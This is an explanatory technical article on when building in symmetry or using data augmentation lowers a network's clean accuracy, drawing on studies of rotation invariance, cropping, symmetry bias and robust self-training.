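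Wang and colleagues tested the bound with a network invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. Printed 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data and can be rotated into each other, so the bound predicts at most 90% accuracy. The network scored 92.5%, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary convolutional network. It probably exceeded the bound because a turned 9 is not exactly a 6 in every font. Nearly all of the loss was on 6s, where accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%, and 9s, where it dropped from 96.1% to 76.2%. On handwritten MNIST digits, overall accuracy fell from 98.2% to 96.2%. The largest drop was on 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because the mirror image of a handwritten 2 can look like a 5.

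They also trained a simulated robot on a mixture of two tasks. In a stacking task, mirroring the scene mirrors the correct action. In a sorting task, the red cube always goes to the left, so the mirrored action is wrong. If a fraction c of the episodes are stacking episodes, a mirror-equivariant network can succeed in at most a fraction 0.5 + 0.5c of all episodes, and the measured success rate followed this limit closely.

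Imposing the wrong symmetry can hurt a network's performance. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, used a task whose symmetry was known exactly to compare a network constrained to the wrong symmetry group with an unconstrained one. The constrained network did worse, even though the wrong group had the same orbit size as the right one and used the same amount of computation.

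### When the label stays the same but the pose is informative

A rotated chair is still a chair, so the lower bound for furniture is zero. Invariance can still lower clean accuracy, because orientation helps to tell kinds of objects apart. *Distributional Symmetry-Breaking* (Lawrence, 2025) gives an example from birdwatching. Brown creepers walk up tree trunks and nuthatches walk down them. Turning a photograph upside down does not change the species, but an invariant network cannot use the bird's direction to identify it, as a birdwatcher can.

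A perfect invariant classifier may exist in such cases and still be hard to learn. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of two interleaved spirals, one above the other. An ordinary network can separate them with a flat plane between the two heights. For a network that ignores height, the spirals lie in a single layer, so it has to learn a boundary that winds between them. In a version of the sorting task, the left and right sides of the robot's workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirror-equivariant network could in principle tell them apart by learning the shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of episodes, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues call such a symmetry *extrinsic*, meaning that it maps real inputs to inputs that never occur in the data. But their earlier work found cases where an extrinsic symmetry improved performance.

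Whether a half-turn changes the label of a handwritten 6 or 9 is debatable. Wang and colleagues treat it as doing so. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) treats the two digits as distinct shapes that look alike, since a good network can tell them apart in any orientation. The first reading implies that some accuracy is out of reach, while the second implies that a better network could recover it. The MNIST results support the second reading for handwriting. The network that was invariant to half-turns still classified 93.7% of 6s and 95.3% of 9s correctly, which would be impossible if turned 6s and 9s were identical.

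### Measuring symmetry bias

*Symmetry bias* means that a dataset shows some versions of an input more often than others. Lawrence and colleagues measure it with a classifier test that needs no labels:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Apply a random transformation to every input in one half and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an input came from.
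4. Report its accuracy on held-out inputs.

If all orientations are equally common, the halves look alike and the accuracy is about 50%. If every object has one recognisable standard pose, it approaches its maximum. That maximum is 100% for rotations by any angle but lower for a small group. With quarter turns, a random draw leaves a quarter of the "rotated" half upright. Those inputs make up an eighth of the total and look exactly like originals, so the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. In general, if an orbit has r members and they occur in the data with probabilities θ₁, …, θ_r, the best accuracy is

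1 − ½ [ min(1/r, θ₁) + … + min(1/r, θ_r) ]

This equals ½ when every θ is 1/r.

The test found strong bias in every benchmark that Lawrence and colleagues tried. Its accuracy was about 87% on MNIST with quarter turns, which is close to the maximum possible. With three-dimensional rotations, its accuracy was more than 92% on the ModelNet40 shapes, about 90% on QM7b (7,211 small organic molecules) and about 98% on QM9 (roughly 133,000 small organic molecules). The bias in QM9 probably comes from the software that generated the molecular structures, which can align them by default. The same test works for other symmetries. In a dataset that describes crystals as text, the order of the atoms should not matter, but a classifier could detect shuffled lists with 95% accuracy. Other researchers had already noticed that training on shuffled lists made a language model worse at generating crystals.

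A dataset can have strong symmetry bias that is useless for the task. If a program has laid every molecule along the same axis, the alignment need not reveal anything about the property to be predicted. Lawrence and colleagues therefore add a task-dependent measure. A small, untrained equivariant network assigns a pose to each input, and a second network learns to predict the label from the pose alone. The measure is

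t = (loss when the inputs are randomly rotated) ÷ (loss with the original inputs)

A value of 1 means that pose does not help to predict the label. The reported values are 1.41 for ModelNet40 and between about 1.02 and 1.05 for QM9, which fits the idea that pose is informative for furniture and vehicles but not for molecules.

This measure is less reliable than the classifier test. It depends on the network that assigns the poses, and a pose with three continuous angles can identify the individual object, so a powerful second network might infer the label from it. The measure was also uninformative on MNIST, where four possible poses cannot reveal much about ten digits.

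### What rotation training did to clean accuracy

Lawrence and colleagues then trained networks with and without random rotations and tested both on unrotated data. Training with rotations lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 97.6% on MNIST and from 78.1% to 62.0% on ModelNet40. An earlier version of the paper gives slightly different figures, including a larger drop on MNIST, from 98.9% to 96.6%. The small loss on MNIST makes sense if a digit's shape is almost enough to identify it without its orientation, as with the three stable cues above.

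The ModelNet40 figures come from a small graph transformer. A larger transformer gave the following accuracies:

| Training shapes | Original test shapes | Rotated test shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 7.9% |
| Randomly rotated | 76.8% | 75.7% |

This is the pattern of the two-cue example, with a much more severe failure after the shift. The data cannot account for all of the smaller network's 16-point loss, because the larger network, trained with the same rotations, reached 76.8% on the original shapes, compared with 62.0% for the smaller one. Much of that loss must come from the smaller network itself or its training. A later section covers further evidence from rotation training in other point-cloud networks.

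Rotation training helped on molecules, however. For QM7b, it cut the error in predicting the dipole moment by nearly half on unrotated test molecules. The dipole moment is a vector that describes how electric charge is spread over a molecule, and it turns with the molecule. Predictions of single-number properties improved less. Rotation training also helped on nearly all the QM9 properties, although QM9 had the strongest symmetry bias of the four datasets. The classifier test alone therefore does not predict whether augmentation will hurt. Even within ModelNet40, the classes with the most recognisable poses did not consistently lose the most from rotation training.

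Rotation training may help on molecules because small parts of an object appear in many orientations even when the whole object does not, so a network may benefit from learning to handle those parts in every orientation. When Lawrence and colleagues cut the QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods of bonded atoms, the classifier test result fell to 67.6%. But small patches of ModelNet40 shapes also have little orientation bias (55.6% for patches of 10 points), and rotation training hurt there, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

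Building the symmetry into the architecture also loses the pose information. Lawrence and colleagues prove that an equivariant network trained by gradient descent reaches exactly the same weights whether the training objects are all upright or each is rotated separately, provided the starting weights are the same and rotation doesn't affect the loss. Such a network therefore cannot learn from the fact that chairs are usually upright.

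### A cost even when the rule ignores the nuisance

Lawrence and colleagues also analyse a simpler model, ridge regression, which fits a linear rule with a penalty on large coefficients. The data have d features, but the correct output is a linear function of only the d₀ features that the transformations leave unchanged, plus noise of variance σ². The true rule is therefore exactly invariant. The features may be correlated in any way, which allows for symmetry bias. In this model, augmenting with every transformation is equivalent to deleting the non-invariant features.

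Take n training examples, with n > d + 1, and let the ridge penalty shrink to zero. The expected errors on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, are

ordinary training: σ² d / (n − d − 1)

augmentation: σ² d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1)

averaging over the orbit at test time only: σ² T / (n − d − 1)

Since d₀ is smaller than d, augmentation always beats ordinary training in this setting, even on biased data. T equals d₀ when the invariant features are uncorrelated with the others, and grows without limit as the correlation becomes nearly perfect.

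For example, suppose each input is three numbers whose order should not matter. Their sum is the only invariant feature, up to scaling, so d = 3 and d₀ = 1. With 20 examples, the error is 0.19σ² for ordinary training and 0.056σ² for augmentation. If the other two features account for 90% of the variance of the invariant one, T is 10 and averaging at test time gives an error of 0.63σ², more than three times that of ordinary training. The error grows because the fitted coefficients of strongly correlated features have large errors that offset one another, and averaging removes some of the coefficients but leaves the errors in the rest.

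Large neural networks usually have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and in that regime augmentation can do worse than training without it. Lawrence and colleagues study data in which a limited number of strong patterns each combine one invariant and one non-invariant feature in equal parts, while all other variation is weak. If there are fewer such patterns than training examples, then in the limit of strong correlation neither method has systematic error, but augmentation has the larger random error. This is because a model with more features than examples also fits the noise in its training labels. The noise does less damage when it is spread over many weak features, and augmentation leaves fewer of them. They add that in this regime augmentation can hurt even when the data have no symmetry bias, which is a reason to be cautious about theorems that predict no loss of accuracy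 in that case.

These results apply to linear rules, while real networks also learn which features to use. Still, the results show that augmentation can reduce clean accuracy even when the true rule is invariant.

### Losses hidden in the average

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on some classes. The best-known case involves random cropping, a standard augmentation that cuts out part of a photograph and enlarges it. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and lowered the minimum crop size in steps from 100% of the picture to 8%. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68% to 46%, and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%. These figures are averages over 20 runs, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the drops.

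For each of the 1,000 classes, they then tested the hypothesis that cropping improves accuracy. At 95% confidence, they rejected it for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a small vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) had earlier found that random cropping hurt 12.3% of classes, with losses of 22 points on cassette players and 21 on maillots (a kind of swimsuit). The 12.3% includes any drop between pairs of trained networks, however small, so it isn't comparable with the 4.5%.

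The losses can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise species in the iNaturalist dataset. Random cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

Part of their explanation is that the same crop can leave the label correct for one class but wrong for another. Some objects remain recognisable when only 8% of the picture is left, while others become ambiguous at about 50%. They prove that if some augmented pictures have wrong labels, a network that fits all its augmented training data perfectly must learn a wrong rule. Wrong labels can't be the full explanation, since weight decay, which penalises large weights and doesn't transform the inputs, also helped some classes and hurt others.

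In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the apparent damage comes from ImageNet's labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but many pictures show several objects, and some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They rescored the predictions with ReaL, a set of human-checked labels that allows several correct answers per picture. For the 50 classes with the largest original losses, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 5 points to 1. The number of classes losing more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. For barn spiders, the drop disappeared, and the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy.

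The fall from 5 points to 1 probably overstates the effect of the labels. Kirichenko and colleagues picked the 50 classes for doing badly under the original labels, and classes picked for an extreme score on one measure tend to look less extreme on another. The count of 37 classes doesn't have this problem, because it uses the new labels throughout. By that count, better labels remove about half of the large losses.

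In the worst-affected cases, about 53% of the networks' confusions were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between classes with nearly the same meaning. The other 10% involved unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. A tight crop of a car may contain only a wheel but still carry the label "car". The network then learns to answer "car" for pictures of wheels, and accuracy falls on "wheel", even though the harmful crops came from "car" images.

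This explains a failed remedy. Balestriero and colleagues had stopped cropping the classes that lost accuracy and found that those classes kept getting worse. If the explanation is right, the classes to crop more gently are the ones that the network has begun to predict too often, such as "car". Kirichenko and colleagues tried both policies, measuring accuracy with the original labels:

| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes | Other 950 classes |
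|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Gentler for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Exempting the affected classes lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. Cropping the over-predicted classes more gently recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points that separate strong from mild cropping, but lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. In a small vision transformer, adjusting only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected group from 52.3% to 55.5%.

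## Is invariance free when the nuisance says nothing about the label?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it is. Yang and colleagues prove this under three assumptions:

1. Every image belongs to exactly one transformation set, so the sets of different images do not overlap.
2. The family of networks includes every invariant function, meaning every function that gives one output to each whole set.
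3. For someone who knows which set an image belongs to, the particular version adds no information about the label.

The third assumption allows the label to be uncertain. For example, a smudged digit may be a 1 with probability 70% and a 7 with probability 30%, as long as those probabilities are the same at every slant.

Their Theorem 1 requires only the first two assumptions. It shows that any function with the lowest worst-case loss is invariant, as mentioned earlier, and that one can find such a function by minimising the ordinary loss among invariant functions only. Theorem 2 adds the third assumption and shows that a function with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss.

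The proof of Theorem 2 starts with a function that has the lowest ordinary loss. All versions in a set have the same label probabilities, so the same output is best for all of them, such as (0.7, 0.3) for the smudged digit. Giving every version that output makes the function invariant without raising its ordinary loss. An invariant function's worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss, and no function's worst-case loss is below its ordinary loss. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, and any function that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss. If every version occurs in the data and the loss has only one best output for given label probabilities, every function with the lowest ordinary loss is invariant.

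The third assumption can hold even when the nuisance helps to predict the class. It holds on ModelNet40, where pose is predictive but does not change the class, so the best invariant classifier loses nothing there. Theorem 2 is compatible with the large losses on ModelNet40 because it describes the best possible function, which training may not find. The assumption fails in the two-cue example, where the nuisance cue adds information about the label even when the stable cue is known.

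The training procedure also differs from the theorem. Nobody knows where an image lies within its set, so Yang and colleagues search the same range around every training image. If a handwritten 1 already leans 20 degrees, a search of up to 30 degrees includes a lean of 50, which may never occur in the data. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the theorem.

### Why the argument fails for small pixel changes

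Much robustness research concerns small changes to individual pixels. The set around an image then contains every image that differs from it by at most ε at each pixel. These sets overlap, so an image belongs to more than one, and the first assumption fails.

For example, suppose each image is a single pixel, 60% of the images are As with brightness 0.45, 40% are Bs with brightness 0.55, and ε is 0.1. A classifier that splits at 0.5 has a clean accuracy of 100% but a worst-case accuracy of zero, because a change of 0.1 can move any image across the split. A classifier that labels the As correctly under every change must also label brightness 0.55 as A, so it misclassifies the Bs even when they are unchanged. The best possible worst-case accuracy is therefore 60%, and a classifier that reaches it also has a clean accuracy of 60%.

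Overlapping sets do not always lower clean accuracy. If the As were at 0.2 and the Bs at 0.8, the split at 0.5 would be right under every change. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that real photographs are like this. The pixel changes in such research are meant to be too small for people to notice, so a human is both accurate and robust. The loss of clean accuracy in networks therefore needs another explanation.

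### Averaging can improve an imperfect predictor

For a predictor that is not yet optimal, invariance can reduce error. Any predictor f splits into two parts:

f(x) = f̄(x) + r(x)

where f̄(x) is the average of f over the orbit of x, and the remainder r(x) averages to zero over each orbit. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, prove that if all versions are equally common and the correct value is the same for all of them, then

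(mean squared error of f) − (mean squared error of f̄) = average of r²

The right-hand side is never negative, so averaging never hurts.

Suppose an input has two versions, the correct value is 0.8 for both, and the network predicts 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other. The squared errors are 0 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.08. The orbit average is 0.6, which has a squared error of 0.04 on both versions. The remainder r is 0.2 on the first version and −0.2 on the second, so the mean of r² is 0.04, which equals the reduction in mean squared error.

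The result changes if the badly predicted version makes up only 5% of the data. The original error is then 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, and averaging raises it to 0.04. Lawrence and colleagues give the general formula, in which t is the correct value:

(error of f) − (error of f̄) = average of r² − 2 × average of (t − f̄)r

When all versions are equally common, the last term is zero because r cancels within each orbit. Here r averages 0.18, so the difference is 0.04 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.18 = −0.032. Averaging helps only if the badly predicted version makes up more than 25% of the data. The correct value is always the same for both versions, so the nuisance carries no information about it. The loss comes from averaging a bad prediction on a rare version with a good prediction on a common one.

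Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, apply the same split to training. For any quantity f computed from symmetric data,

variance of f = variance of f̄ + average variance within an orbit

Part of the random error in the training loss depends on which objects happen to be in the training set, and part depends on which version of each object appears. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) explains that, if the data are exactly symmetric, training on every version of each object removes the second part and leaves the expected loss unchanged. If the data are only approximately symmetric, Chen and colleagues show that averaging over versions also adds a bias, which depends on how far the transformed data lie from the original data. Augmentation can then help or hurt. In their own test on CIFAR-10, random crops and flips raised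 a ResNet-18's accuracy, and the gain was larger with half the training images, as one would expect if augmentation mainly reduces variance.

In the linear regression described earlier, with n examples and d₀ invariant features out of d, Elesedy and Zaidi find that averaging at test time lowers the expected error, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, by

σ² (d − d₀) / (n − d − 1)

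With 10 features and 31 examples, invariance to any reordering of the features leaves d₀ = 1, and the gain is 0.45σ². Invariance to flipping the sign of one feature leaves d₀ = 9, and the gain is only 0.05σ². With fewer examples than features, invariance produces a gain even if the labels contain no noise.

*Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of models. If the data and the model class share a symmetry, symmetrising a predictor cannot raise its true expected loss. Results of this kind rely on a convex loss, such as squared error, and accuracy isn't convex. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on one version of an input and 0.1 on the other. Averaging the two predictions gives 0.35 on both versions. The mean squared error, measured from a target of 1, falls from 0.485 to 0.4225, but accuracy falls from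 50% to zero, even though the data are perfectly symmetric.

Exact averaging can also take too much computation. A list of 20 items, for example, has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders to average over. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) treats the amount of computation as a neglected problem and develops a polynomial-time method for learning with exact invariance.

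### Correctly labelled views can raise ordinary error

With few training examples, augmentation can lower clean accuracy even if every label is correct and the true rule is invariant. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for linear rules with a three-dimensional example.

Let the correct output be y = x₁ + x₃. The nuisance transformation adds some amount to x₁ and x₂ and subtracts the same amount from x₃, which leaves y unchanged. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many linear rules fit it. This example uses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the *minimum-norm* rule, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

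Ordinary training gives the coefficients (0, 0, 1). Now add the transformed view (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The minimum-norm rule becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). It fits both inputs and is exactly invariant, but the correct rule is (1, 0, 1). If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 9, the expected squared errors are

ordinary training: 1² × 1 + 0² × 9 = 1

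with the extra view: 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5

The extra view shows that the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1, but not how to divide that total between them. The minimum-norm rule divides it equally, which gives weight to the irrelevant x₂, which varies most. If both variances were 1, the extra view would cut the error from 1 to 0.5.

In general, let v be the part of the correct rule that the extra views newly reveal, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

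(ordinary error before) − (ordinary error after) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The term vᵀΣv is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The other term can be negative, because new information about one combination of features can worsen the coefficients of others. In the example, the two terms are 2.5 and −4. In this setting, extra views cannot raise the error if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if there is enough data for the training inputs and their views together to determine every coefficient.

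The same trend appears in real networks. On CIFAR-10, training against worst-case pixel changes lowers clean accuracy, but the drop shrinks with more labelled images. If no classifier could be both accurate and robust, or if the network were too small to represent one, some drop should remain even with unlimited data. The trend therefore supports the finite-data explanation, although it does not show that deep networks err in the same way as minimum-norm linear rules.

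Noise in the labels adds the risk mentioned earlier, that augmentation can hurt even on perfectly symmetric data. Lawrence and colleagues give a formula for uncorrelated features of equal variance, with more invariant features than examples. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, the error after full augmentation approaches

(1 − n/d₀) + σ² n / (d₀ − n)

for a true rule whose squared coefficients sum to 1. The same formula with d in place of d₀ gives the error of ordinary training. With 100 examples, 300 features, 110 invariant features and σ² = 0.25, ordinary training has an error of 0.79 and augmentation 2.59, because augmentation leaves only 110 features to absorb the noise. This does not contradict Elesedy and Zaidi. They average the outputs of a rule that is already trained, whereas augmentation changes which rule training finds.

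Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, derive conditions under which augmentation helps or hurts when some labels are wrong. They describe augmentation as an amplifier of uncertainty that makes learning less stable. One plausible reason is that every augmented copy of a mislabelled picture repeats the wrong label.

Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, bring the theory somewhat closer to neural networks. They study networks in which only the last layer learns, and their augmentations need not preserve the distribution of the data. If μ is the average feature vector over the views of an input, Λ is the covariance of the features between views, and θ holds the last layer's weights, then the average squared error over the views is

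(y − θᵀμ)² + θᵀΛθ

The term θᵀΛθ penalises weights on features that vary between views, as the spread term described earlier does. In simulations where the fixed features could not represent the true rule exactly, augmentation substantially reduced variance without the steady rise in bias that earlier theory had suggested more augmentation would cause. The analysis does not cover networks that learn their features.

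### Robust self-training

Raghunathan and colleagues use their analysis to justify a remedy called *robust self-training*. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new network on both collections, with the ordinary loss plus a loss on the worst view of each input.

In the three-feature example, an invariant rule that fits the training input must have coefficients of x₁ and x₂ that add up to 1. Among these rules, robust self-training picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary rule. x₂ varies much more than x₁ in those inputs, so the method gives x₂ little weight. The resulting rule, (0.9, 0.1, 1), has an error of 0.1² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.1, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 2.5 for plain augmentation.

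For linear rules with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, the method provably never has a higher ordinary error than the rule it starts from, and its worst-case error equals its ordinary error. The ordinary error cannot rise because the method moves to the nearest candidate rule, which cannot increase the distance to any other candidate, including the correct rule.

They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. "Adversarial" training uses gradient search to find damaging pixel changes.

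| Nuisance | Training method | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel changes | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Pixel changes | Adversarial + robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Pixel changes | Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Rotations and shifts | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | Worst-of-ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
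| Rotations and shifts | Worst-of-ten + robust self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

For pixel changes, robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost. Ordinary self-training is a fairer baseline because it used the same extra photographs, and robust self-training was still 4.6 points below it. The method therefore eliminates the loss in the linear theory but not in these networks. For rotations and shifts, there was no loss to recover, and clean accuracy still rose by 0.8 points. Without an ordinary self-training run for that case, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra photographs alone.

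### Limited capacity

The second assumption of Yang and colleagues fails if the network cannot represent the best invariant function. Suppose a classifier can only split a line at one point, labeling everything to the left A and everything to the right B. On clean data, the As are at 1 and the Bs at 2, so a split at 1.5 is perfect. A nuisance transformation adds 3, which puts the transformed As at 4 and Bs at 5. No split classifies all four groups correctly. Splits at 1.5 and 4.5 each get three of the four right, so augmentation does not favor either, but the split at 4.5 is only 50% accurate on clean data.

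A learner that kept track of which inputs were original would choose 1.5. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) proves a general version of this. If no available classifier fits all the transformed data, a method that treats original and transformed inputs alike, as augmentation does, cannot be optimal and can reduce accuracy. When a perfect classifier is available, augmentation still isn't optimal, but a learner can be optimal without distinguishing original inputs from transformed ones.

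How often capacity matters in practice is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that it fully explains the accuracy losses they study, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled training sets. But a network that can fit its training set may still be unable to represent the right function on new inputs. The larger transformer also loses less accuracy on ModelNet40, which is consistent with limited capacity, but the two networks may differ in more than size.

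### Training images that differ from test images

Rotating a photograph blurs it slightly and leaves empty corners, which Yang and colleagues fill with black. A network trained only on such images may adapt to these artefacts and do worse on clean photographs. One of their CIFAR-100 experiments is consistent with this. Adding the untransformed images to the worst-of-ten images in each training step raised clean accuracy from 68.8% to 73.0%, above the 70.2% of ordinary training, while worst-case accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.9%. But this also meant that each step used two versions of each picture instead of one, which may explain part of the gain in clean accuracy.

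Mismatch between training and test inputs explains little of the loss on ModelNet40, where rotating a point cloud creates no blur or black corners. The smaller transformer that Lawrence and colleagues trained on rotated shapes scored 62.4% on rotated test shapes and 62.0% on original ones. If unfamiliar test inputs were the problem, it should have done clearly better on the rotated shapes. A network with rotation symmetry built in, which needs no rotated training shapes, scored 60.1%.

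### Losing the arrangement of parts

Some rotation-invariant point-cloud networks describe each small patch of an object by the distances and angles within it, then pool the descriptions. This can discard how the parts are turned relative to one another. For example, an open laptop and one folded flat consist of the same two panels, so their patches differ only near the hinge.

A network that loses the relative orientation of an object's parts is invariant to turning each part separately, which is far more invariance than the task requires. Turning the whole object never changes the label, but turning one part can. The lower bound that Wang and colleagues derived can therefore be above zero for the larger orbits produced by turning parts separately.

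The geometry implies that such features can lose information, but it is still a conjecture that this loss explains much of the drop in trained networks' accuracy. The design of *HFBRI-MAE* (2025), a point-cloud network built on hand-designed invariant features, indirectly supports the conjecture. The network combines distances and angles within each patch with three further distances and two angles that describe how regions are arranged across the object.

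## What happens when image classifiers are trained against small rotations and shifts?

Worst-case accuracy rises sharply, while clean accuracy may fall or rise depending on the dataset and the details of training. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers. They rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels, about a tenth of the picture's width, and measured worst-case accuracy on the usual grid of 775 positions. The figures are averages over five runs:

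| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst-case | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random augmentation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random augmentation + KL penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst-of-ten | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst-of-ten + KL penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Worst-of-ten + squared penalty | 90.5% | 77.1% | 96.5% | 92.6% |

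Even the ordinary networks had trained on random shifts of up to 4 pixels, so rotation probably causes most of their failures. In a similar CIFAR-10 experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 66% of pictures correctly no matter how they were shifted, 25% no matter how they were rotated, and 3% no matter how the two were combined.

### Separating the cost of augmentation from the cost of the penalty

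On CIFAR-10, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. Adding the KL penalty lowered it by about another half point and raised worst-case accuracy by 15 points. In worst-of-ten training, the harder views lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Adding the penalty then lowered it by a further 1.4 points and raised worst-case accuracy by 6.3 points.

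The penalty's effect is clearest in runs that applied the classification loss to both the original picture and the worst of ten transformed versions. Without the penalty, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.4%, which is 1.3 points above ordinary training, and worst-case accuracy was 68.1%. Adding a squared penalty lowered clean accuracy to 91.1% and raised worst-case accuracy to 75.9%. Training against rotations therefore need not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, although adding the penalty did.

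Other runs applied the classification loss only to original pictures and used the transformed versions only in the penalty. Clean accuracy was 90.8% with worst-of-ten and KL, and 88.3% with the squared penalty. These runs also dropped the random shifts from the classification loss, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty. Engstrom and colleagues found that leaving random crops out of ordinary training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6% to 90.3%.

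Clean accuracy fell as λ grew, while worst-case accuracy stayed near its peak over a wide range of λ. Yang and colleagues tuned λ only for worst-case accuracy. A smaller λ would probably have kept most of the worst-case gain and lost less clean accuracy.

### Why SVHN gains and CIFAR-10 loses

House numbers appear at many angles because people mount them crookedly and photograph them from the side, so learning to ignore tilt helps a network on the ordinary SVHN test set. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are mostly upright, so training on tilted images helps little on the clean test set and may remove a useful cue. Yang and colleagues give this explanation, which fits their theorem that invariance does not reduce clean accuracy when the nuisance carries no additional information about the label.

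That explanation must be incomplete, though, because random augmentation lowered clean accuracy on SVHN too, by 1.5 points. Accuracy rose above that of ordinary training only with the addition of a penalty or a search for the worst view. One possible reason is that random augmentation shows the network almost no unaltered pictures, whereas the penalty compares each transformed picture with its original. That would not explain why worst-of-ten training without a penalty also helped.

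Two datasets of very small images are also a narrow basis for a general rule. A conference reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues called the datasets highly specialised and asked why the paper had no ImageNet results.

### Larger photographs and the effect of borders

Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels. The "random" column gives accuracy when each test picture is rotated and shifted once at random.

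| Dataset | Training method | Clean | Random | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

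On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points and raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5. Worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed above 99% with every form of rotation training.

The randomly augmented networks did better on rotated pictures than on untouched ones, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. This pattern suggests the mismatch described earlier, in which a network adapts to artefacts such as black corners, since a lost cue can't produce it.

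Two further experiments support this for CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded every training and test picture with a black margin wide enough that no rotation cut anything off, and the loss of clean accuracy from random augmentation fell from 2.6 percentage points to 0.4. Filling the empty corners with a mirror image of the picture instead of black also reduced the loss to 0.4. On ImageNet, however, random augmentation still lowered clean accuracy by nine points with the black margin, so something else must cause most of the loss there.

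The choice of border also affects the measured invariance. The CIFAR-10 network trained with mirrored corners had a worst-case accuracy of 54% on test pictures with mirrored corners and 41% on those with black corners, so part of what it had learned was specific to mirrored corners.

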